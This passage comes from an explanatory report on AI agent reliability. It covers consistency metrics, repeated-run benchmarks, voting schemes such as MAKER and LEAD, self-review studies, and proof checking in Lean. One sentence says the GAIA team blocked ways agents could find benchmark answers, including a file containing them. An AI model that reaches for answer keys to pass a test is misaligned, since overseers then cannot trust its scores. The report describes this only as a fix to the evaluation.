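| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Predictability | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Robustness | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.973 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 can be compared fairly on outcome consistency because their average accuracies, 20.5% and 79.5%, are equally far from 50% and the minimum consistency score is the same for both. Consistency rose by only 0.07 in the two years between them, but it mostly reflected repeated failures for Claude 3 Haiku and repeated successes for GPT-5.5.

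These figures also allow a rough estimate of pass^3. The accuracy and outcome consistency of all three models match what three runs per task would produce, although the paper describes five. If there were three runs, Claude 3 Haiku had mixed results on 7 of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 on 6 and GPT-5.5 on 5. Claude 3 Haiku would then have solved one to three tasks in all three runs, GPT-5.2 12 or 13, and GPT-5.5 18 or 19.

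On that reading, the share of tasks solved every time rose by at least 19 percentage points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, at least as much as accuracy did. Outcome consistency, meanwhile, changed by the equivalent of one task. So the finding that consistency lags behind accuracy depends heavily on counting a task that a model fails every time as fully consistent.

Predictability also depends on accuracy, but in the other direction. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score rises as it becomes more accurate, even if it gets no better at predicting when it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench. Predictability accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain in overall reliability from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

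A reviewer of the February 2026 version on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asked whether the twelve metrics were correlated with one another. If consistent models also tend to be better calibrated, the overall score counts the same strength twice. The reviewer also questioned the equal weights and the reliance on agents' own confidence ratings, but called the gap between accuracy and reliability a significant result.

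### Two benchmarks and models up to May 2026

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks, and a model's scores can differ greatly between the two benchmarks. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that agents' rankings can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It adopts the four dimensions and adds two for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory: whether they can recover from failures and whether people can govern them.

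The settings may also have favoured older models. Rabanser and colleagues limited randomness by setting the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models don't offer that option, so they ran with their default settings. A larger share of the recent releases are reasoning models, and the extra randomness could have hidden some of their progress in consistency.

The final version of the paper corrected a mistake in the consistency formula, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The original formula gave a task zero unless every run had the same outcome, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. The team also blocked three ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including a file that contained them and online copies of the benchmark.

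The main conclusion still held after these changes and the addition of four models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study includes no model from the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5 generations, so it can't show whether the gap persisted through the second half of 2026.

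### Repeated attempts at everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of current models, with 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits four people's diets, budgets and journeys. It works from a folder of 180 files, in which an old web page lists a venue as open but a later email shows that it's closed for a private event.

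In November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran 12 models at three levels of reasoning effort in five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions. One model ran in only four of the harnesses. With three attempts at each combination, there were 53,100 runs in total.

Averaged over every combination of model and harness, agents succeeded on 44.4% of attempts. They succeeded at least once in three attempts 61.2% of the time and on all three attempts 28.2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra came first, with 62.5%, 75.1% and 48.8% on the same three measures.

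The table shows eight of the models. The last column is pass^3 divided by average success, which is the chance that the other two attempts both succeed if one has succeeded.

| Model | Average success | Pass^3 | Chance of repeating a success twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
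| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |

More accurate models generally repeat their successes more often. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. But Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is distinct from capability, because two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability until they are close to perfect. For example, the average success rates of Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5 are within half a point of each other, but Claude Opus 5.5 is more likely to succeed three times in a row.

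In these results, the size of the consistency gap also depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on 26% of tasks, and the average configuration had mixed results on 33%. By the Princeton formula, their outcome consistencies are similar, at about 0.77 and 0.71. By pass^3, GPT-6 Astra is 1.7 times as consistent as the average configuration.

Some of the inconsistency comes from the grading. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the tested models, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and an agent passed one of these only if it met every criterion on a list. When Koc and colleagues had the judge regrade 40 unchanged submissions, six received both a pass and a fail. An agent that did equally good work three times could therefore get a mixed result, which lowers pass^3.

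The strict criteria also turn small omissions into failures. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name all the files behind the decision, which the user had asked for. These look like execution errors, since the agent had the instruction and used the evidence. Without the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate would rise from 62.5% to 74.7%.

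Other tests also show that agents often fail to repeat their successes. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports that scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) to pass^3 (success in all three). On ShellBench, the factor is 2.2 for the average configuration and 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra, but the two tests' tasks are too different for this comparison to show a trend. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), agents passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of them every time. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^3, 78.8%, on 17 engineering problems.

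### When a model repeats the same mistake

Consistent behaviour often goes with correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee them. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models were 82% to 87% accurate on tasks where their runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% accurate on tasks where they followed four or more. Much of this gap may reflect difficulty, because easy tasks produce both uniform behaviour and correct answers. Among hard tasks alone, three of the four models were more accurate when their behaviour varied.

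In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) ran three models five times on each of ten problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet varied least between runs and succeeded most often, in 58% of attempts. GPT-5 varied about twice as much and succeeded in 32%. But 71% of Claude's failures came from misreading the problem in the same way on every run, so more attempts, or a vote among them, would not have fixed those failures.

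### Evidence from successive generations

ShellBench compares models at a single date. The best evidence on change over time comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents on 507 business tasks where the agents' actions change a system's state. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose by about a quarter, from 46.3% to 58.3%, while pass^20, the chance of 20 successes in a row on a task, quadrupled from 11.8% to 46.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, released between the two, had a pass^20 of 22.0%. If GPT-6 Astra had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so it must have succeeded almost every time on a large share of the tasks and failed often on many others.

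GPT-5.2 averaged 46%, but only about 12 of those percentage points came from tasks it could be expected to complete every time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58%, with 47 points coming from such tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from reliably completing tasks that GPT-5.2 completed only occasionally. Fewer execution errors would produce this pattern, but so would steadier planning.

These pass^20 figures are slightly too high. They appear to come from raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task solved 19 times out of 20 a score of 36% instead of zero. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 attempts for 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The overestimate is small compared with the gap between the two models, and the upper end of the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's pass^20 is only 14.5%.

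Among other developers' models, a higher average success rate did not always come with greater consistency. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, more than any other model tested, but it solved only 17.6% of them on all 20 attempts (pass^20). Four models had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra, but only Claude Opus 5 had a higher pass^20 (47.5%).

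## Can repetition and self-review remove a model's errors?

In November 2025, researchers reported that a system built on a small OpenAI model had made more than a million consecutive Tower of Hanoi moves without an error. The system queried the model several times for each move and kept the answer that gained a clear lead in votes. Voting works when the model makes only occasional mistakes, but it fails on steps where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. Asking a model to review its own work has helped less reliably. Leading models of late 2026 can correctly identify the step that caused a run to fail only about half the time when given the run's record.

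### One request per move

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task into single steps, takes a vote on each one, and discards replies that look unreliable.

The 20-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1), and MAKER handles each one separately. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which ordinary software copies into the next prompt. Because the prompt supplies the plan, the task tests execution. The prompt also leaves out the model's earlier replies, which rules out most self-conditioning.

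For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them has *k* more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped version is less likely by a factor of ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*. This factor is the same for every such pair, so the chance that the vote picks the right answer is

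1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

If *p* is above one half and the answers are independent, this chance approaches one as *k* grows. The table shows the result for the 20-disk puzzle if the model makes one error in 1,000 steps.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong move after voting | Expected errors in the whole puzzle | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | practically zero |
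| 2 | about 1 in a million | 1.05 | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same error rate, a lead of four would be enough for a puzzle a thousand times as long.

Voting also changes how much a model's accuracy matters. Without voting, a model would need an error rate of about one in 20 million to have a 95% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. With voting, a model that errs on one step in 1,000 needs a lead of three votes, and a model that errs on one step in ten needs a lead of eight. The less accurate model errs a hundred times as often but needs only about three times as many answers, averaging about 10 per move compared with about 3.

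This works only if each request is short. If a request covered 10,000 moves, a model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would complete it correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. Nearly all the wrong attempts would differ from one another, so it would take a very large number of attempts for any answer to gain a lead. According to the paper's cost formula, this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one move at a time.

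### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on random samples of moves. Voting can work on longer puzzles only if these rates stay stable, and they hardly changed as the researchers added disks. Relatively small models without special reasoning training had error rates similar to those of reasoning models. Of the commercial models compared, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors per step, but gpt-4.1-mini was the cheapest for the whole task, including the cost of extra votes.

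This similarity between models fits the running-sum results, where models with 8 billion or more parameters scored nearly the same on a single step. The similarity doesn't show that written reasoning is unnecessary. In all the replies the paper reproduces from gpt-4.1-mini, the model works through the position before giving a move, and the models used similar numbers of tokens.

For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini with a lead of three, so the run took more than three million replies. It finished without a wrong move. Voting settled most moves in the first three rounds, after which the number still undecided fell exponentially, as the formula predicts.

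One move took 18 votes to decide. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model sometimes mistook the first disk in a list for the top one. When it did, it tried to put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was disk 2, which the rules forbid. The model wrote the resulting position in two different ways across these wrong replies, which split their votes and made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

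Errors like this are the main threat to the method, because they recur when the model is given the same prompt again. MAKER tries to reduce them by discarding any reply that exceeds 750 tokens or breaks the required format. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter replies. In one example, the model misread the position and then produced contradictory reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

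Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they clearly affected repeated errors. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. This happened on many more moves when Meyerson and colleagues counted long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply removed some of these double errors.

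In an earlier check, two runs of gpt-4.1-mini over the same 10,000 moves had no errors in common, which suggested that errors rarely recurred. But at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the check could easily miss a handful of error-prone moves among a million.

The completed run is strong evidence that voting can make a long procedure reliable, although one success isn't enough to estimate how often MAKER would succeed. The Tower of Hanoi also suits the method unusually well because every step has one right answer, a few lines of text describe the whole position, and all the moves are about equally hard. In a preliminary test on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the models split up the problem themselves and vote on each split. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit ones.

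### Moves that most votes get wrong

Checkers Jumping is much less suited to voting than the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, even though it takes fewer moves. With *n* checkers of each colour, it takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 255 when *n* is 15. Pushkin and Abbé found a few positions where models failed consistently. At some of these, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time with 12 or more checkers of each colour, and GPT-5.2 was wrong more than half the time with 15.

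Voting lowers accuracy on steps where a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise repeats the same wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten cuts this to under 2%. On one of GPT-5.2's hardest moves, all 100 sampled replies gave one of just two boards, whereas in MAKER's worst case the wrong votes were scattered across different answers.

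The table shows the share of puzzles solved. In voting, an answer needed a three-vote lead to win. The last column shows results for LEAD, a method Pushkin and Abbé designed for these hard steps.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | Moves | One request per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
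| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

GPT-5.2's results rule out a uniform error rate. If it were equally likely to err at every move, its 36% success with 14 checkers would imply about 31% success with 15, but it solved none of the 15-checker puzzles. Voting raised its success to 100% with 14 checkers and 96% with 16, but did not help with 15 or 17. Voting fails when a puzzle contains a hard step, and a longer puzzle may happen to avoid one.

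When the models failed on the hard steps, they usually chose a legal move but then copied the board wrongly. In long blocks of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 to add one. Dai and Fan's models had similar trouble counting identical symbols. In the Tower of Hanoi, every disk has its own number, which makes positions easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they did not test this.

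### Looking a few moves ahead

LEAD first prompts the model for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts that move. If any differ, it prompts the model to write out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that conflicts with a move it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the move in question, and LEAD keeps prompting the model until one candidate leads by three votes.

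A model can be more accurate on a move when it starts earlier in the sequence. On its hardest move with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier. A correct first move seems to help the model stay correct, which is the beneficial side of self-conditioning. MAKER loses this benefit because it shows the model only one step.

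Combining sequences from different starting points mattered most. Without it, o4-mini's success with 13 checkers fell from 76% to zero. When Pushkin and Abbé kept the different starting points but shortened the sequences to the minimum, success was 28%.

LEAD can still accept a wrong answer if every reply in the first round agrees on it. If a model gave the same wrong answer 90% of the time, 17 replies would all agree on it about 17% of the time, and 70 replies less than 0.1% of the time. Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the first round to 70 replies for GPT-5.2 with 17 checkers, because the replies in smaller rounds too often agreed on a wrong board.

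The method also uses far more tokens than ordinary voting. With 13 checkers, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for voting. With the checkers, it used about 36,000 tokens for each move, an operation that a short program does instantly.

Combining different models may remove errors with less compute. Pushkin and Abbé found that, with 13 checkers, the hard steps were largely different for each model. A move that one model nearly always gets wrong may therefore be easy for another. Pushkin and Abbé did not test a vote among several models, which would fail on any step that most of them got wrong in the same way.

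### Are a larger model's remaining errors random?

Whether voting still helps better models depends on which errors they stop making first. If their occasional slips disappear before their consistent mistakes do, voting will help less and less.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models the same question at least 30 times. They divide the error into bias, which measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which measures how much its answers scatter around that average:

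error = bias² + variance.

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that makes the same mistake every time has an error-incoherence of zero.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one with probability *p*. If error is measured by squared distance, one of the versions that Hägele and colleagues used, the total error is 2(1 − *p*) and the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence is *p*. Voting will remove nearly all the errors of a model that is right 70% of the time, which has an incoherence of 70%, but it will make a model with an incoherence of 30% wrong almost every time. For voting to work, the right answer has to be the most common one, so some randomness in the answers is not enough.

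In tests of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the effect of size on incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. On the easier questions in a general-knowledge test, larger models made fewer errors, and a larger share of their remaining errors were consistent. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were as random as smaller models' or more so, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Reasoning length mattered more than model size. Errors were more random on questions that led to longer reasoning, and this relationship was almost identical at every size.

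These questions test knowledge and judgement more than execution, but another experiment in the paper comes closer to following an algorithm. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function, then had each network continue from its own outputs. Larger networks ended up closer to the lowest point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. A larger share of their remaining error was therefore random, which is more promising for voting.

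On the hard steps in Checkers Jumping, however, GPT-5.2 still made consistent errors that voting could not fix, even though it handled longer puzzles than o4-mini. The two experiments suggest that larger models will keep making both kinds of error, in proportions that depend on the task.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* of o4-mini's answers to each difficult science question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and the bias did not change, as theory predicts. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it can't reset the situation. An agent can still generate several possible decisions and vote on them before it takes a step it can't undo, such as sending a payment.

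### Voting on a running sum

Voting helped much less in the running-sum task than in MAKER. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn many times without writing out its working, and kept the most common total. They sampled enough answers to use as many tokens as a chain of thought would. Voting helped only slightly with one word per turn, and with two words per turn it did much worse than a single answer with a chain of thought.

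The formula for voting suggests a reason for the second result. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one, and it may often not have been when the model had to add two values at once without writing out its working. MAKER's model wrote out its working for every move, which kept each answer's chance of being right far above one half. The answers in the running sum also shared a long context that could contain earlier wrong totals, so they were less independent than answers to a fresh prompt.

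If a model can't do a step without writing out its work, it is better to use extra tokens for one chain of thought than for many quick answers. Once the model gets the step right most of the time, voting among several answers can remove many of the remaining errors.

### Asking a model to check its own work

In self-review, a model checks its first answer instead of answering repeatedly. Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at every turn of the running sum, and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary, before adding the next number.

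Gemma 3 models that wrote a chain of thought did better in the early turns when they checked their work. But the checks used up their context window sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than without the checks. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. Their reasoning showed that they often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic mistakes.

Checking a running sum is a long procedure. At turn 100, a full check takes 100 steps, each a lookup and an addition, so a model with an error rate of one in 1,000 steps would get the check wrong about 10% of the time. A full check at every turn would take 5,050 steps over 100 turns, compared with 100 for the original task. Self-review makes more sense when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, such as when a model can substitute a solution back into an equation.

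Thinking models often correct themselves without being told to. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared thinking models with ordinary versions from the same families, mostly at 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to label faults in the models' written reasoning, then measured how often a model reached the right answer despite at least one fault. On competition mathematics, thinking models did so in 41% of cases and ordinary models in 18%. On a logical reasoning test, the rates were 11% for thinking models and 25% for ordinary ones.

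These figures overstate how often models repair their mistakes, because the list of faults includes skipped steps and lucky guesses. A lucky guess is a right answer reached through wrong reasoning, so it always counts as a recovery even though the model corrected nothing. This probably helps explain the reversal, because the ordinary models took more shortcuts on the logic test and many of those shortcuts worked.

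Explicit corrections seem to help. Among solutions with at least one fault, those in which the model revised an earlier step were right 39 percentage points more often. Nyandwi and colleagues also had one small thinking model solve each problem eight times. Its attempts that included a correction were about 27 points more accurate than its other attempts at the same problem. This comparison controls for problem difficulty, but it can't prove that the corrections caused the better results.

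Self-correction was less strongly linked to accuracy in larger models. On visual mathematics problems, solutions that included a correction were 30 points more accurate than those without one at 2 billion parameters, but only 6 points more accurate at 32 billion. The larger thinking model still corrected itself in 61% of its solutions. Correction may have helped it less because it made fewer mistakes or because its remaining mistakes were harder to fix.

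### Do stronger models make fewer but deeper errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposed the second of these explanations as a general rule. On this view, stronger models no longer make shallow errors such as arithmetic slips, and their remaining errors come from misunderstanding the problem. Rereading the solution then helps little, because the model misunderstands the problem the same way again.

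Li gave 500 school mathematics problems to three older models and asked each one to check the solutions it had got wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong solutions | Corrected on review | 95% interval | Share of errors in calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94% | 30 | 5 (17%) | 6–35% | 22% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 148 | 43 (29%) | 22–37% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 168 | 45 (27%) | 20–34% | 62% |

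DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, but this is weak evidence that stronger models generally correct a smaller share. It had only 30 errors, so the intervals for the models' correction rates overlap widely. Each model classified its own errors, and no person checked the labels. The correction rates also don't correspond to the types of error. Claude 3 Haiku had a much smaller share of calculation errors than GPT-3.5 but corrected a slightly larger share of its errors.

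The comparison also uses a different set of problems for each model. The 30 that DeepSeek-Chat got wrong are probably harder than the 168 that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so DeepSeek-Chat's lower correction rate may reflect the difficulty of the problems rather than the depth of its errors. A fairer test would compare the models on problems they all got wrong.

The hypothesis has spread despite these weaknesses. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) discuss it alongside an earlier, widely cited finding that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside help. They write that if the hypothesis is right, self-correction could become less reliable as models improve. They find that correction works better when something outside the model guides it.

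The hypothesis is less discouraging when a model is given the procedure. Under the hypothesis, calculation slips, which are execution errors, are shallow errors that a model can often fix. Deep errors are misreadings of the problem, and a clear procedure leaves less room for those. But the hard steps in Checkers Jumping don't fit this division, because leaving one checker out of a row is a very shallow error and the models still repeated it.

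A stronger reason to doubt self-review in accurate models is that they have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. Li asked the models to correct only solutions already known to be wrong, but a user without the answers would have to ask for a review of every solution. GPT-3.5 fixed 45 errors and had 332 correct answers, so reviewing everything would raise its accuracy if it spoiled fewer than about 14% of the correct answers. DeepSeek-Chat fixed 5 errors and had 470 correct answers, so spoiling just over 1% of them would cancel the gain.

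A model could limit the damage by revising only answers it believed to be wrong, but the tested models were poor at identifying wrong answers. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its wrong solutions, DeepSeek-Chat 57% and Claude 3 Haiku 10%. Li does not report how often the models rejected correct solutions. Without that rate, even 82% does little to show good judgement, because a model that rejected every solution would score 100%.

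### Repeating the repair

If one review doesn't find the mistake, further reviews may not either. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having them revise their own faulty programs up to ten times in response to feedback. The first revision produced 53% of the total improvement. For between 38% and 49% of the programs they never fixed, the models returned the same wrong program on all ten attempts.

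Whether revision fixed a failed program depended mostly on the task. Revision was 36 times as likely to succeed if another of the model's first attempts at the same task had passed. It therefore mainly helped with tasks the model could already solve some of the time, where simply trying again might also have worked. Showing the model all its earlier attempts did not help, and on the hardest set of problems it lowered revision's success rate by 7.5 percentage points.

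### Finding the step that went wrong

To repair a long run, a model has to find where the run went wrong. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the records of 126 failed agent runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. Eleven language models read each record and named one step as the mistake. The models were judging other systems' work, and they did not have to decide whether anything was wrong, because every run had failed.

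GPT-5.5 did best, naming the marked step in 45% of the runs. Picking a step at random was right 12% of the time. The best method that used only the structure of the run, such as which steps depended on which, scored 21%. The next three language models scored too close to GPT-5.5 for Zhao and colleagues to rank them with confidence.

They later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the same records. Over repeated attempts, these newer models scored between 45% and 50%. That is at most six more correct runs out of 126 than GPT-5.5 had, so the newer models showed little or no measurable gain.

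The true ability of these models may be somewhat higher. Zhao and colleagues cut each step to 1,500 characters, which could have removed the evidence of a mistake, and they gave no credit for naming a neighbouring step. People may also disagree about which of several mistakes was decisive. Even so, a system that restarted from the step one of these models named would choose a different point from the human reviewers in about half of the runs. Restarting too early would only waste work, but restarting after the original mistake would leave it in place.

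## Does a more capable model still need external checking?

On a task of fixed length, a more capable model can need a less thorough check. But people tend to give better models longer tasks, which need more thorough checks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that ran to 17 million lines. Experts declared it correct the next day because software had tested all of it. Few other kinds of work have such an exact test, and even an exact test can't show whether the user asked for the right thing.

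### How good does a check have to be?

If a million-step task has to succeed 99% of the time, the constant-accuracy formula allows about one uncorrected error per 100 million steps. GPT-5's implied error rate on the single-reply running sum was one in 9,750 steps, about 10,000 times that limit.

Now suppose that a program checks every step and the model redoes any step that fails. The only errors left are the ones the check misses, so

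remaining error rate ≈ model's error rate × share of errors the check misses.

| Model's error rate | Errors expected in a million steps | Errors the check may miss, million-step task | Errors the check may miss, billion-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | all of them | 1 in 1,000 |

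To reach 99% success, an external check can miss at most a share of errors equal to 0.01 divided by the number of errors the model makes per run. Any model working at its 50% horizon, however capable, makes about 0.69 errors per run, so its check can miss at most about one error in 69. If tasks get longer as fast as error rates fall, more capable models will need checks that are just as good.

The model's error rate also determines how often its work needs checking. At one error in 10,000 steps, the chance of completing a million steps without an error is less than one in 10^43, so testing only the final result and starting again after each failure would almost never work. Checking every 1,000 steps would work, because about 90% of those stretches would be right the first time. At one error in a million steps, 37% of whole runs would be right, so the model would pass a final check in fewer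 than three attempts on average. Reducing the number of checks matters most when a person has to do them.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, but some steps in Checkers Jumping are harder than others. If a model gets one step wrong 90% of the time and the check misses one error in 100, the system will accept a wrong answer at that step about 8% of the time. Voting would do far worse if the wrong answers were all the same. If the check caught every error, the model would need ten attempts on average to get past the step. A good check can therefore get a model through steps where voting fails, provided that the model sometimes gets them right.

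### Running a program instead of following the steps

A model that knows an algorithm can often write it as a program and let a computer run it. Guo and colleagues compared this with written reasoning on their swapping puzzles, which an ordinary search program solves in under a tenth of a second. Across twelve models, accuracy ranged from 17% to 42% with reasoning alone and from 76% to 94% with tools. By comparison, prompting for longer reasoning added only 0.8 percentage points, and training on solutions of the ideal length added 0.9.

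The models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o, so newer models would probably do better without tools. But even a newer model has more chances to make a mistake as the task gets longer if it writes out every move. A program for the Tower of Hanoi is the same length for 20 disks as for 5, so the model's chances of making a mistake don't increase with the number of moves.

A slip in execution affects one step, while a bug in a program affects every step that uses the faulty line. Bugs are therefore often easier to find with a few small test cases, but a missed bug does more damage. For example, a payroll program that uses last year's tax rate will pay everyone the wrong amount even if it carries out every calculation correctly.

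Guo and colleagues limit their argument to tasks where the model must track one exact state, and make no such prediction for summaries or conversation. Many office procedures fall between the two. A program can total a column of expenses, but deciding whether an email means that a restaurant is closed usually takes a model or a person.

### How proof checkers catch a model's errors

Some tasks are too open-ended to hand over to a program, but a program can still check the result. Mathematical proof is the clearest example. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a small program called the kernel checks every proof and rejects any that contains an invalid inference.

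Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs are one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense the model writes and the model has to try again. Errors slow the work but don't reach the finished proof.

Results from 2026 support the argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If one line in 10,000 had been wrong, it would have contained about 1,300 errors. The finished proof doesn't show how many mistakes Claude made while writing it, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate.

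Formal proofs used to take far more human work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Comparing line counts exaggerates the difference, because AI-written proofs can be wordy. Hales mentions one that was pruned from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

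These proofs needed a capable model as well as an exact check, because a checker can reject a bad proof but can't supply an idea for a good one. If a model has almost no chance of finding a valid argument, unlimited attempts and a perfect checker won't help in practice.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

Checking the Riemann proof involved more than running one program. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions and explains how the proof met each one:

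1. **The statement is correct.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge's code proved.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked from an exported copy that any malicious code in the original files could not reach.

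Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 175,187 modules. Lean's kernel rechecked all of them without rejecting any, and the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, but the checking programs produced the verdicts.

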